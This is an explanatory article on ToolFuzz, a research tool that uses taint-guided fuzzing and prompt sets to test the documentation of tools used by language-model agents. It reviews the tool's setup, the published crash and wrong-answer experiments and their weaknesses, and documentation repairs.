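# ToolFuzz: automated testing of the tool documentation that AI agents rely on

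## What ToolFuzz tests and how to set it up

ToolFuzz is an open-source program for testing the tools that AI agents use, especially their documentation. An *agent* here is a language model that can call tools and use their output to answer a user. A *tool* is a function, such as a web search or a file reader, that the agent can call with arguments. ToolFuzz writes realistic user requests, passes them to an agent, and records the ones on which the tool crashes or the agent answers wrongly. It comes from the Secure, Reliable, Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich. Milev, Balunović and colleagues presented it in *ToolFuzz* (March 2025) as the first automated method for testing tool documentation.

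### How an agent uses a tool

One of the tools that Milev and colleagues wrote for their experiments, search-mail, searches a user's inbox and takes keywords, a label and the sender's address as arguments. Suppose a user asks which emails about diamonds from a certain address are in the spam folder. The agent's software sends the model this request together with the name, description and argument notes of every available tool. The model makes a plan, and if the plan requires searching the inbox, it writes a call to search-mail with "diamonds" as the keywords, "SPAM" as the label, and the address. The software runs the function and returns its output to the model, which either calls another tool or writes the answer for the user.

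The model only produces text. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "orchestrator" for the software that turns this text into a real function call. Neither the user nor the orchestrator normally explains the tool to the model, so the model has to rely on the *tool documentation*, which consists of the name, description and argument notes covering what the tool does and how to call it.

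*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as ⟨name, description, schema, implementation⟩, where the schema lists the arguments and their types and the implementation is the code. The model has to choose and call tools using only the name, description and schema. A programmer who is unsure what the label argument accepts can open the source file or ask whoever wrote it, but the model has only the documentation and whatever it learned in training about similar tools, so it guesses when the documentation leaves something out.

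Faulty documentation is common. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. They found that 3,449 servers (about 32%) gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 (about 29%) lacked descriptions of the return value. Anyone can publish such a server, so these figures reflect what an agent is likely to encounter among public tools and may overstate the problem for tools a careful company writes for itself.

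### What can be wrong with the documentation

Milev and colleagues distinguish underspecified, overspecified and ill-specified documentation.

*Underspecified* documentation leaves out something the caller needs. The search-mail tool accepts six labels: INBOX, SPAM, TRASH, UNREAD, STARRED and IMPORTANT. This list appears only in a code comment, and the model gets only the note "Assigned label to the email." A user might reasonably ask for a tax email with the label "finance", but if the model passes "finance" to the function, it causes an error. The request about diamonds works only because the user happened to name a folder on the list.

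Loose documentation can also lead an agent to call the wrong tool. Milev and colleagues grouped their tools by domain and tested them with requests meant for other groups. They found 492 requests that led to unintended tool use, across 53 tools.

*Overspecified* documentation makes a tool look narrower than it is. Another example tool in the ToolFuzz paper summarises text, but its description mentions only fairy tales, naming Hansel and Gretel, Snow White and a few others. When a user asks for a shorter version of a passage from Winnie-the-Pooh, the model may not recognise that the tool applies. Wang and colleagues call this outcome a missed invocation but attribute it to descriptions that are too vague, so apparently both overly narrow and overly vague descriptions can cause it.

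*Ill-specified* documentation is wrong. For example, the find-clothing tool filters clothes by size, designer, colour and other attributes, but the note for its colour argument reads "The email of the user who sent the email." The same sentence appears in search-mail, where it correctly describes the sender's address. Milev and colleagues label find-clothing as underspecified, however, since its whole description is one line about filtering clothing items. The categories overlap because a wrong note also leaves out the correct information, so they are more useful as a checklist for repairing documentation than as a strict classification.

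### The two failures ToolFuzz looks for

ToolFuzz does not proofread. It looks for the failures that bad documentation causes, and it recognises two.

A *runtime failure* is a user request, such as the one for mail with the label "finance", that leads the agent to call a tool in a way that raises an error. A *correctness failure* is a request that the agent answers wrongly although nothing crashes. Milev and colleagues describe an agent with a tool for searching PubMed, the database of medical literature. When asked for cancer papers from 2020 that use RNA technology, the tool returned a paper from September 2024 without raising an error. The paper uses *erroneous prompt* for a request that a testing method reports as causing either failure.

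ToolFuzz has separate testers for errors and wrong answers because they need different detection methods. A few lines of code can catch an error, but a wrong answer looks like any other answer, so a person or program has to judge it, usually without a known correct answer for comparison.

### Why ordinary fuzzing does not work here

ToolFuzz is named after *fuzzing*, a standard way of testing software. In its simplest form, as The Fuzzing Book describes it, the tester feeds random characters to a program to try to make it fail. A unit test, by contrast, checks that a known input gives a known output. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, says that unit tests check functional correctness, while fuzz tests use varied and often malformed inputs to test robustness and security. Fuzzing is appealing because nobody has to think of the failing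 case beforehand. Companies and open-source projects now use it widely.

Milev and colleagues ran American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known ordinary fuzzer, for hours without getting one realistic test case. American Fuzzy Lop repeatedly alters its inputs and builds on the alterations that reach new parts of the code.

Random strings are also a poor fit because no user would ask for them and no agent would send them. A junk string in the label argument of search-mail will certainly raise an error, but the developer learns nothing about the documentation from it. The code may also be correct. The function is right to reject "finance", and the fault is in an English sentence that a conventional fuzzer never tests.

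Fuzzing a single function normally requires a driver, which is code that turns the fuzzer's random output into valid arguments (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *FalseCrashReducer*). ToolFuzz also needs to turn arguments that break the function into sentences a person might type, and it uses a language model to do this.

### Installing and running it

The setup instructions are in the project's README, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (2025) reproduces in full. ToolFuzz runs on Python 3.10 and depends on LangChain, a library for building agents. The user downloads the code, runs install.py, which installs a local package named toolfuzz and its dependencies, and sets an OpenAI API key. The developers strongly recommend a virtual environment because the script installs into whatever environment is active.

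The download command in that copy of the README points to a GitLab server at ETH instead of the public GitHub repository, eth-sri/ToolFuzz. Downloading the code from GitHub is safer, but the folder name in the next command then has to change too.

The package offers two testers, RuntimeErrorTester for crashes and CorrectnessTester for wrong answers. They share most of their settings.

| Setting | What the user supplies | Tester |
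|---|---|---|
| llm | the model that writes the test requests | both |
| tool | the tool under test | both |
| agent | the agent under test, inside a wrapper | both |
| fuzzer_iters | how many iterations the fuzzer runs | RuntimeErrorTester |
| prompt_set_iters | how many prompt sets to generate | CorrectnessTester |
| additional_context | use cases, or facts about the tool's surroundings | CorrectnessTester |

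A *prompt set* is a group of differently worded requests that should get the same answer. The additional context can stay empty, but some tools give sensible results only in a known setting. For a file tool, the context might list the existing folders.

Each run needs a model to generate requests and a model to run the agent. The `llm` setting selects the first, and only OpenAI models work there without extra programming. The user chooses the second when building the agent. In the README's example, both agents use GPT-4o-mini. The crash test of LangChain's DuckDuckGo search tool also uses GPT-4o-mini to generate requests, with ten fuzzer iterations. The correctness test of the PubMed tool uses the larger GPT-4o to generate them, with five prompt sets.

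The wrapper, a class named TestingAgentExecutor, lets ToolFuzz run agents from different libraries in the same way. The developers supply wrappers for common agents, and the README lists four supported frameworks: LangChain, Microsoft's AutoGen, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. There is also an example script for Composio. For any other framework, the user writes a class that runs the agent and a ToolExtractor class that reads the tool's name, documentation and arguments from its code.

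After setup, test() starts the run and save() writes the reports. Each tester produces an HTML page for reading and a JSON file with the raw data. The tools actually run during a test, so any tool that can delete files or execute commands should run in a sandbox.

In July 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded the ToolFuzz repository with 20 stars, one fork, no open issues and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. The last change was on 20 July 2025, about four months after publication. The developers had tagged no releases, so a team that wants repeatable results would need to record which commit it used. This looks like research code with a small following, but it still runs. Ananto and colleagues used it on 273 MCP servers for their October 2026 paper, with GPT-4.1-mini and a budget of ten iterations.

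### The experiment behind the published figures

Nearly all the figures quoted for ToolFuzz come from one set of experiments by Milev and colleagues. They tested ReAct agents, a common design in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models are from 2024 and well behind those of late 2026. The failure counts depend on those agents as much as on the tools, because a stronger model might do better with the same poor documentation. For example, the six labels of search-mail are also labels in Gmail, so a model that made the connection could guess them.

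One of the two sources of tools was LangChain's community collection, which held 96. ToolFuzz uses the 32 that need no API key, so that others can repeat the work. These include tools for web and literature search, file operations, HTTP requests and running Python. In practice, most take a single argument, typically a string, so the documentation has to explain the string's format. The selection is reasonable, but it excludes the two thirds of the collection that require an account or a paid service.

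The other 35 tools were written for the paper, 33 for runtime failures and 2 for correctness failures. ToolFuzz prints the code of three, including search-mail. These three do no real work and only raise an error when an argument breaks a rule that the documentation should have stated. Such tools can show whether a method finds a known gap in the documentation, but not how often gaps occur in practice. They also favor any method that can read the code, because the rules are written there.

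With no earlier method to compare against, Milev and colleagues built two baselines from plain prompting of GPT-4o. In *documentation-only prompting* the model receives the tool's name and documentation and nothing else. To find runtime failures, the authors ask it for requests that will make the tool crash, and give it the example of a division tool: a user might ask to divide 10 by 0, or how to share out apples evenly with no friends left. They then try the requests on the agent. To find correctness failures, they ask for requests that will make the tool produce an incorrect answer. *Documentation-plus-code prompting* is the same except that the model also receives the tool's source code. (The paper calls the baselines "ToolFuzz gray-box" and "ToolFuzz white-box", which makes its tables confusing, since neither uses the ToolFuzz method proper.)

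Both baselines tend to generate unrealistic requests. Examples include a request for the nearest time machine rental, a request for Italian recipes on arXiv (which hosts scientific papers), and a file path made of two dots repeated dozens of times.

For wrong answers, the baselines also need a judge. Theirs is a second model that sees only the request and the agent's answer and decides whether the answer is correct. ToolFuzz's judge, the *LLM oracle*, scores the agent's answer against an expected answer that a model has written beforehand. Every reported failure was then checked by hand to calculate the *false discovery rate*, the share of reported failures that were not actually failures. Because ToolFuzz and the baselines differ both in how they write requests and in how they judge answers, either difference could explain a gap between their false discovery rates. The obvious control, giving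 the baselines' requests to ToolFuzz's judge, was not run.

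## Finding requests that crash a tool

ToolFuzz's crash tester first looks for arguments that make the tool fail, then has a language model write user requests that might lead an agent to pass those arguments. Plain prompting skips the first step, so the model has to guess which requests will crash the tool.

One tool in the ToolFuzz paper searches for places on OpenStreetMap, a free online map. It takes one argument, a text query. The documentation that Milev and colleagues print for it mentions finding places by name and simple queries such as "libraries in San Francisco". It doesn't mention that the code rejects any query of 100 characters or more, so the model has no information about this limit until a call fails.

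### From a bad argument to a user request

The search for bad arguments starts with *taint analysis*, which means marking a value and following it through a program. The Fuzzing Book's *Tracking Information Flow* shows how to do this in Python. A marked string behaves like an ordinary one, but every string the program derives from it carries the same mark. If the program cuts a marked "hello" down to "hell", the shorter string is still marked. Security testers often use taint analysis to check that text from an untrusted user cannot reach a dangerous operation without being cleaned first.

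ToolFuzz's argument generator, the *taint fuzzer*, uses the technique to see how the tool's code handles each argument. In the map-search code, the relevant step is the comparison between the query's length and 100. The analysis needs access to the running code. Ananto and colleagues note that because MCP servers run in a separate process, the fuzzer instead chooses values for them based on each argument's type.

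The fuzzer then generates values that fit its findings. Some come from Faker, a Python library that makes up realistic data such as names and addresses, and others come from dictionaries or a language model. For map search, ten street addresses joined into one string are well over the limit.

ToolFuzz calls the tool with these values, without an agent, and collects those that raise errors. This step is ordinary fuzzing with better inputs and needs no language model.

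Some of the collected arguments are useless because no agent would ever send them. To remove these, ToolFuzz runs a sanity check in which it tells the agent to invoke the tool with exactly the bad argument. If the model refuses, perhaps because the documentation clearly rules the value out, ToolFuzz drops the argument, since an ordinary request is unlikely to produce a call that a direct order didn't. The check is probably lenient because models tend to follow explicit instructions, so an argument can pass even if the agent wouldn't choose to send it.

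Next, a model turns the surviving arguments into requests. It is told to imagine being a user and to write requests that will invoke the tool with one of the bad arguments. The instructions end with "Make use of the given arguments!", which probably explains why some of the requests sound odd. For example, an argument with ten addresses becomes a request with all ten pasted in. ToolFuzz's wrong-answer tester has an extra step that makes stiff requests sound more human, but the crash tester does not.

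Finally, ToolFuzz gives each request to the agent and keeps it only if it still causes an error. The agent sees the documentation and chooses its own arguments, so it could avoid an error by shortening a long query or splitting it into ten searches. In the paper's example, the ten-address request did raise an error. A request for a hospital in the Andromeda Galaxy returned "top 0 results", which is a reasonable response and not a runtime failure, since nothing crashed.

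### The same number of errors from far fewer requests

Milev and colleagues compared this procedure with their two prompting baselines. The last column below is the number of requests tested per unique error.

| Method | Requests tested | Erroneous prompts | Unique errors | Requests per unique error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 | about 80 |
| Documentation-only prompting | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 | about 759 |
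| Documentation-plus-code prompting | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 | about 487 |

All three methods found roughly the same number of distinct errors, but ToolFuzz needed only about a ninth as many requests as documentation-only prompting and a sixth as many as documentation-plus-code prompting.

About 30% of ToolFuzz's requests crashed a tool, compared with 39% and 34% for the two baselines, but the baselines repeated the same errors much more often. ToolFuzz produced about 24 prompts that caused an error for every unique error, compared with about 165 for documentation-plus-code prompting and about 298 for documentation-only prompting. Anyone without a good way of grouping duplicates would therefore have fewer repeats to read through with ToolFuzz.

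According to the paper's abstract, ToolFuzz found 20 times more erroneous inputs than prompting. That figure is consistent with the tests for wrong answers, but in the crash tests ToolFuzz found far fewer erroneous prompts than either baseline. This isn't a weakness, because thousands of requests that trigger the same error are little more useful than one.

The saving may be smaller than it appears in the table. New errors usually get rarer as testing goes on, so the baselines may have found most of theirs early and spent the remaining requests on repeats. If documentation-only prompting had already found 35 of its 38 errors after 3,000 requests, most of ToolFuzz's advantage would disappear. The paper gives only final totals, not error counts at an equal budget. It also doesn't report how many direct calls the fuzzer made to each tool. Calling a local function costs almost nothing, but repeatedly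 calling a paid web service could be expensive or use up its daily quota.

Milev and colleagues attribute the efficiency to Faker. They add that ToolFuzz avoids the *degenerate* prompts that the baselines generate, such as the file path made of endlessly repeated dots.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives little evidence for it. It lists ten examples of degenerate or otherwise unrealistic requests but doesn't count how often each method produces them. One of the ten is "Find the population of New York", which a real user could easily type. ToolFuzz's own worked example contains the Andromeda hospital, so ToolFuzz produces some unrealistic requests too.

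### Which errors each method found

The paper also counts the tools in which each method found each type of error. A tool with two types of error appears twice, while a tool with several errors of one type appears once, so these counts do not add up to the unique errors above. For the LangChain tools, which people actually use, the counts are:

| Type of error | ToolFuzz | Documentation only | Documentation plus code | All methods combined |
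|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output parsing | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Wrong argument type | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong argument syntax | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| HTTP error | 8 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Tool-specific error | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Output too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **16** | **17** | **30** |
| **Total without output parsing** | **12** | **7** | **7** | **19** |

The comparison depends on whether the output-parsing errors in the first row are tool failures. If they are, ToolFuzz found slightly fewer failures than plain prompting, and its only advantage is efficiency. If they come from the agent framework, they should be excluded, and ToolFuzz found clearly more real failures than either baseline. The unique-error totals would then presumably shift in its favour too, but the paper does not break them down by type or explain where the parsing errors arose.

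The paper's label for the row, "ValueError: output parsing", suggests that the error comes from the LangChain framework rather than from a tool. In LangChain's source code, the program that runs the agent raises a ValueError beginning "An output parsing error occurred" when it cannot read the model's reply, before it calls any tool the reply might have asked for. According to the reference page for LangChain's *handle_parsing_errors* setting, the default is to raise the error instead of sending it back to the model for another try. LangChain's advice in *OUTPUT PARSING FAILURE* includes more precise formatting instructions and a more capable model, neither of which involves repairing a tool.

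The counts are also consistent with this reading. If a model occasionally garbles its reply regardless of the tool, a method that sends more requests will trigger parsing errors with more tools, and the baselines sent six to nine times as many. Among the synthetic tools, which the authors wrote for the experiment, all methods together found parsing errors in only one. The three synthetic tools whose code appears in the paper return their output directly as the agent's answer, so the model writes no final reply and has one less chance to garble something. But those three also fetch no data, whereas many LangChain tools do, so a similar pattern would appear if tools were failing to parse the data they fetched. The framework explanation seems more likely, but settling the question would require the original error logs.

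Anyone testing an older LangChain agent can turn on handle_parsing_errors before the run. That should keep many of these errors out of the report.

Even without the parsing row, ToolFuzz's lead is uncertain, because eight of its remaining 12 entries are HTTP errors, which arise in exchanges with a web service. Milev and colleagues present ToolFuzz's results on tools that use external services as a strength. Some of these errors probably come from badly formed arguments that better documentation would prevent. But a service can also reject a request because it is overloaded, and a made-up web address can fail because no such page exists. If the HTTP errors are also left out, ToolFuzz has four entries, documentation-only prompting has two, and documentation-plus-code prompting has three. These are too few to rank the three methods.

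All three methods missed a lot. ToolFuzz alone found half of the combined total of 30. That total is doubtful because the combined figure for tool-specific errors is 5, although the separate methods found only 0, 1 and 2. Most of the entries ToolFuzz missed were in the parsing row, but even without the parsing and tool-specific rows, it missed four entries that a baseline found. A team that wants to catch as many crashes as possible could reasonably also run documentation-plus-code prompting, which takes little work to set up.

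On the synthetic tools, ToolFuzz has 22 entries, compared with 18 for documentation-plus-code prompting and 11 for documentation-only prompting. Most of these are syntax errors, where the argument has the right type but the wrong form. ToolFuzz found them in 13 tools, documentation-plus-code prompting in 11 and documentation-only prompting in 4. Access to the code therefore seems to explain most of the gain, as expected with these tools, and fuzzing adds a little more.

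ToolFuzz did less well on arguments of the wrong type. It found such errors in two synthetic tools, while documentation-only prompting found them in four and the methods together found them in six. A generator that builds values to fit the code may rarely try text where the code expects a number, although an agent might make that mistake.

### When a crash is not a documentation fault

Milev and colleagues write that runtime failure detection "does not suffer from false positives". This is true in that every reported request caused an error. But ToolFuzz is supposed to find faults in documentation, and errors can have other causes, such as an overloaded web service or a reply that the framework cannot read. Milev and colleagues don't sort the 999 erroneous prompts by cause, so we don't know what share reveals a documentation fault.

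Fuzzing ordinary software has a similar problem, because a crash may come from the test code instead of the program being tested. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that fuzzes software libraries and tries to separate the two causes. About 20% of the crashes it classed as library defects were false positives, compared with 94% to 99.7% for three other fuzzers. In 12 cases, the system failed to find the rules for valid use in the library's documentation, so it attributed a crash to the library when the test had caused it by breaking those rules.

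These percentages are weak evidence about ToolFuzz, which tests agents rather than libraries, but developers can use the same check. When a request crashes a tool, they can look up whether the documentation already contains the rule that the agent broke. If it does, repeating the rule may not help, and the problem may be the model or the documentation's wording. If it doesn't, the crash exposes the kind of documentation gap that ToolFuzz was designed to detect.

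The ten-address request is harder to judge. The missing length limit is a real gap, but few people would paste ten addresses into one map search, and an agent that sends them all as a single query is misusing the tool whatever the limit is. A developer who looked only at the request might reasonably dismiss it.

A better test is whether an ordinary request could break the same rule, and here one could. The query "wheelchair-accessible vegetarian restaurants with outdoor seating near Fisherman's Wharf in San Francisco" is 105 characters long, and an agent might well pass it on whole. So the limit is worth documenting, or the developer could raise it in the code. If only absurd requests could reach the limit, documenting it would hardly be worth the extra text, since the model has to read the documentation every time it handles a request.

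## Finding requests that get wrong answers

Wrong answers raise no error, so ToolFuzz needs another way to detect them. In testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines whether a test has passed. The most reliable oracle is a correct answer written beforehand, but ToolFuzz has none because it generates its requests during the run.

### Comparing answers with each other

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains a way around this problem called *metamorphic testing*, which three researchers proposed in 1998. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the new output has the expected relationship to the original output. For example, 4,817 and −4,817 have the same square, so if a program gives different results for them, at least one must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. For a language model, the simplest rule of this kind is that a reworded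 question should get the same answer.

Rewording is less exact than changing a sign. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 such tests on three models. They checked 967 of the reported failures by hand and found that only 62% were real. Most often, false alarms occurred because the test changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a deliberate misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

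ToolFuzz applies the same idea to agents. It assumes that if the documentation is correct, requests with the same meaning will lead to the same tool calls and results.

### Writing a prompt set

First, a model reads the tool's documentation, along with any additional context from the user, and writes a template question with blanks. For the map-search tool, the blanks might stand for a venue and a city. The model then fills each blank with several phrases that should mean the same thing. Milev and colleagues give "libraries", "public libraries" and "city libraries" for the venue, and "SF", "San Francisco" and "San Francisco CA" for the city. The completed questions form a prompt set. If they contain details that no user would type, such as a full file path, another model call rewrites them to sound more natural.

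The method depends on the requests being equivalent, and some of ToolFuzz's sample fillings are not. One group uses "the server", "the cloud", "the repository" and "the remote branch" as synonyms, but an agent that sends a file to a different place for each is doing what the user asked. Another set abbreviates Sofia to "SF", but in the accompanying sample answer "SF" means San Francisco.

A prompt set from the paper has the same problem. Its four requests ask a terminal agent for the size of a draft law assignment. Two include a directory path, while the others mention only the "Contract Law assignments folder". The agent doesn't know which directory it is running in. It issued four different commands, and only one found the file. Better documentation might help, but two of the requests also gave the agent less information.

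### The three checks

ToolFuzz passes every request in the set to the agent and records the tool arguments and the tool's output. It then makes three checks:

1. Are the arguments identical across the set?
2. Are the tool outputs identical across the set?
3. Does the LLM oracle find the agent's answers close enough to an expected answer?

The first two use exact matching. Comparing tool outputs substitutes for comparing the agent's final answers, which are harder to match because the agent can phrase the same fact in many ways.

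In one of the paper's examples, a request for grocery stores in San Jose is worded four ways, and only one wording returns any results. Those results show that there were stores to find, so a developer can see that something is wrong without having a list of the city's grocery stores. The second check catches this difference.

For the third check, a model stands in for the tool and answers each request from what it learned in training. Another model call combines these answers into one sentence that agrees with most of them. Milev and colleagues call this majority voting, although no program counts the answers. In their sample, three answers put the road distance from Sofia to Zurich at about 1,450 km, a fourth is about San Francisco, and the combined answer is "around 1500 kilometers".

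The LLM oracle then scores the agent's answer from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold. Milev and colleagues chose a scale because a plain yes or no had produced more false alarms.

A score near the threshold is hard to interpret because the oracle compares the agent's answer with both the expected answer and the tool's actual output. In one scoring example, the tool finds no results but the agent correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and the answer gets a 5 for meeting one of the two criteria. By the same logic, an agent that repeats a tool's wrong output would also score about 5, which is right on the threshold. This is a common way for a documentation fault to reach the user.

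Another scoring example is surprisingly lenient. The agent's answer puts Kamala Harris ahead of Donald Trump in a poll but gives her 46% and him 48%. It scores 9 because it mentions both candidates and some percentages.

### Finding the fault from grouped calls

Besides detecting a failure, a prompt set can help to locate it. Milev and colleagues show this with a tool that measures driving distances. Five requests ask for the distance from Paris to Lyon, and the expected answer is about 465 km. Grouping the requests by the arguments that the agent sent gives three groups:

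| Arguments sent | Requests | Distance as printed in the paper | Distance if the results are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "Lyon" | 1 | 939 km | 465 km |
| "Paris, France", "Lyon, France" | 3 | 939 km | 465 km |
| "City of Paris", "City of Lyon" | 1 | 465 km | 939 km |

The printed results seem to be reversed. Milev and colleagues conclude that arguments with the country work well and arguments with only a city work half the time, but this is true only in the last column. The tool's 939 km message also contains the words "City of Paris".

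They therefore changed the documentation to require country names, and the set passed. But if the last column is right, "Paris" had already worked without a country, so the problem may have been the words "City of" instead. Calling the tool with "City of Paris, France" would help to distinguish the two explanations. The grouping helps a developer see where to look, but finding the cause takes another call or two.

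### Why consistent mistakes go unreported

ToolFuzz reports a prompt set only if all three checks fail, which prevents some false alarms. If the agent sends "Paris, FR" once and "Paris, France" the next time, the arguments differ, but the set passes as long as the distance is the same. If a news search returns new headlines for an identical call, the outputs differ but the arguments match, so the set also passes.

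ToolFuzz misses requests that an agent gets wrong in the same way every time. Suppose all five Paris to Lyon requests had led to the same call and returned 939 km. The oracle might reject every answer, but the set would pass the first two checks, so ToolFuzz would not report it. Milev and colleagues say they added the oracle partly because agents can be consistently wrong, but under their rule the oracle can only remove reports, so it cannot recover these cases.

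The San Jose example shows the same weakness. If the fourth wording had also returned nothing, all the outputs would have matched and the set would have passed, so a tool that fails every time can look better than one that sometimes works.

Wrong answers that pass consistency checks may be common. Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could count what their checks missed. In about 27% of their test groups, the original answer was wrong but the check passed. In another 10%, it was wrong and the check failed, so the checks missed nearly three quarters of the groups with a wrong original answer. Some of the answers counted as wrong were probably acceptable, since one of the four tasks allowed several correct answers but had only one on file. Still, documentation faults seem especially likely to cause consistent mistakes, because the agent reads the same faulty text every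 time.

A user who cares about these cases can write a few requests with known answers and run them separately. They could also change the code so that a low oracle score alone triggers a report, but this would produce more false alarms.

### Where the false alarms come from

For tools that take a free-text search query, the first two checks may filter out little. Almost any rewording changes the query, and a different query often returns different results or the same results in another order. Exact matching counts all these differences as failures. The decision then depends on the oracle, and therefore on the quality of the expected answer.

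That answer comes from a model's training data, which can be out of date. One PubMed request that ToolFuzz reported was for the latest research findings on cancer treatment. Findings published after the model was trained would be missing from its expected answer, so it may reject an agent's answer that includes them. Milev and colleagues criticise the baselines' judge for possibly relying on outdated information, but their own expected answer could be outdated too.

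*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports this effect in judges that use their own answers as a reference. This helped when the judge's answer was right but made its verdicts worse when the answer was wrong, because the judge could then penalise correct responses.

Private data causes a similar difficulty, because a model without access to someone's computer can't reliably give the size of a file on it. Milev and colleagues write that the expected answer is "most often sufficient" even for tools that need private access, but they give no figures. Users can describe their files in the additional context, which helps ToolFuzz write sensible requests. But the paper's instructions for producing the expected answer have no separate place for that context.

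Some questions also have many good answers. Two correct lists of grocery stores in San Jose might have no store in common. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a reference answer helped judges on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, judges scored 0.552 on the summaries with only a reference summary and 0.565 without one. The expected answer should therefore be more useful for questions about driving distances than for questions about grocery stores.

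Even a real inconsistency may have nothing to do with the documentation. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models different versions of 19 science and mathematics problems. The most stable model kept roughly the same score in only 79.6% of cases. Some versions added distracting comparisons, so plain rewording would probably have changed the scores less, but models can clearly be inconsistent without a badly documented tool.

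Rerunning a failed prompt set removes only some false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total. Tests failed all ten times in 46% of false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 21% of real faults, and at most 11% of false alarms caused by a poor comparison of outputs. A repeated failure may therefore just reflect a badly reworded request, so it makes sense to read the whole prompt set before changing any documentation.

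### How many reports were real

Milev and colleagues checked every reported wrong answer by hand, comparing the agent's response with the request:

| Method | Requests tested | Erroneous prompts reported | Real failures | False alarms | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 | 46% |
| Documentation-only prompting | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 | 91% |
| Documentation-plus-code prompting | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 | 92% |

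(The paper prints the last two percentages the other way round, but the counts give the figures shown here.)

Someone who reads 20 ToolFuzz reports should expect about nine false alarms, compared with about 18 for either baseline. That is a large improvement, but nine in 20 doesn't fit the abstract's claim that ToolFuzz finds errors "at a low false positive rate".

The claim also fails on the strict definition of a false positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that a method wrongly reports. ToolFuzz wrongly reported 534 correct answers and left 1,365 requests unreported. Even if the agent answered all 1,365 correctly, the rate would be 534 out of 1,899, or 28%, and any wrong answers among them would make it higher. The baselines probably did better on this measure because they reported fewer than 2% of their requests.

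Some of the 534 false alarms may come from prompt sets that exposed a fault. If the swapped Paris to Lyon results are right, four of the five answers were correct, but the set still failed. If ToolFuzz counts every request in a failed set as an erroneous prompt, those four would count as false alarms even though they helped locate the fault.

These tests are also the basis for the abstract's claim of 20 times more erroneous inputs. ToolFuzz found about 57 times as many real failures as documentation-only prompting and 41 times as many as documentation-plus-code prompting. Against the two baselines combined, the ratio is about 24, so 20 is a conservative round number. The gap is wider per request, with ToolFuzz finding about 247 real failures per thousand requests and each baseline finding about 1.5.

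However, these figures count requests, and several requests can expose the same fault. In the crash tests, ToolFuzz found about 24 erroneous prompts for each unique error. If wrong answers repeated at the same rate, its 622 real failures would come from about 26 faults. The baselines had 26 real failures between them, which could in principle come from 26 different faults, though some probably shared a fault. The true number of faults is unknown for all three methods, but ToolFuzz's 20-to-1 advantage in requests could be much smaller in faults.

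ToolFuzz's lead may also come partly from its better-informed judge, since the baselines' judge is given neither an expected answer nor the tool's output. Kumar and colleagues show that such material can change a judge's verdict. They asked a judge to check an answer claiming that some passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong in three attempts. With them, it found the cost and rejected the answer.

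The baselines may therefore have triggered many wrong answers that their judge accepted. Milev and colleagues checked only the reported failures, so the table cannot show how many wrong answers each method missed. Checking a random sample of the unreported answers by hand would give an estimate and also show how often ToolFuzz overlooks an agent that is consistently wrong.

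## Repairing documentation and testing other tools

A developer can tell from a failing request that the documentation lacks something, but often not how to fix it. Milev and colleagues repaired some documentation by hand and then automated the repairs with a language model.

### Repairing the PubMed tool

LangChain's PubMed tool has 34 words of documentation, which list the kinds of literature it covers and end with "Input should be a search query." In the failed search for 2020 cancer papers described earlier, the agent sent the query "cancer RNA technology 2020". Milev and colleagues explain that this query searches only the titles of papers, so the "2020" doesn't restrict the publication date. The tool could therefore return a paper from 2024.

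PubMed has a special syntax for dates. Adding `"2020/01/01"[Date - Publication] : "2020/12/31"[Date - Publication]` to a query limits it to papers published in 2020. Milev and colleagues added a list of searchable fields to the documentation, with examples of a date range, an author search and a query that combines them. The agent then wrote a query with the correct range, and the tool returned a paper from November 2020.

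The syntax came from PubMed's rules, not from the failing request. A model given only that request and the old documentation could write little more than a vague reminder to specify the year, unless it had learned the syntax in training.

The repaired documentation has mistakes of its own. Its examples use the fields "Date - Entry" and "Author - Last", which are not in its list of available fields. The example for papers from 2010 also filters by entry date instead of publication date. The agent chose the publication date anyway, but another model might copy the example. It makes sense to run every example before adding it to the documentation.

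A developer could also change the tool to accept a start year and an end year and build the PubMed query itself, so the agent would not need to know the syntax.

### Automatic rewriting

For the automatic method, Milev and colleagues give GPT-4o the current documentation and the failing requests that ToolFuzz found. The model lists the main problems and their possible causes, checks whether each problem is just a user's mistake, and then writes a manual of at most 100 words. The hand-written PubMed repair is longer, so the limit could be too low for tools with complicated syntax.

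They compared this method with two rewrites that used no failing requests, one based on the documentation alone and the other on both the documentation and the source code. The agent in all the tests was GPT-4o-mini.

The team built two benchmarks for the comparison. The file benchmark has 193 tasks in 32 folder structures, each modelled on a different field, such as real estate or cybersecurity. Each task runs in its own container, and a script then compares the files with the expected result. The GitHub benchmark has 54 tasks in a single code repository. ToolFuzz could use part of each benchmark as context, but neither it nor the rewriting model had access to the test tasks.

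The file benchmark tested LangChain's terminal tool, which runs shell commands, and its File Management Toolkit, which has separate tools for jobs such as copying and deleting files. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

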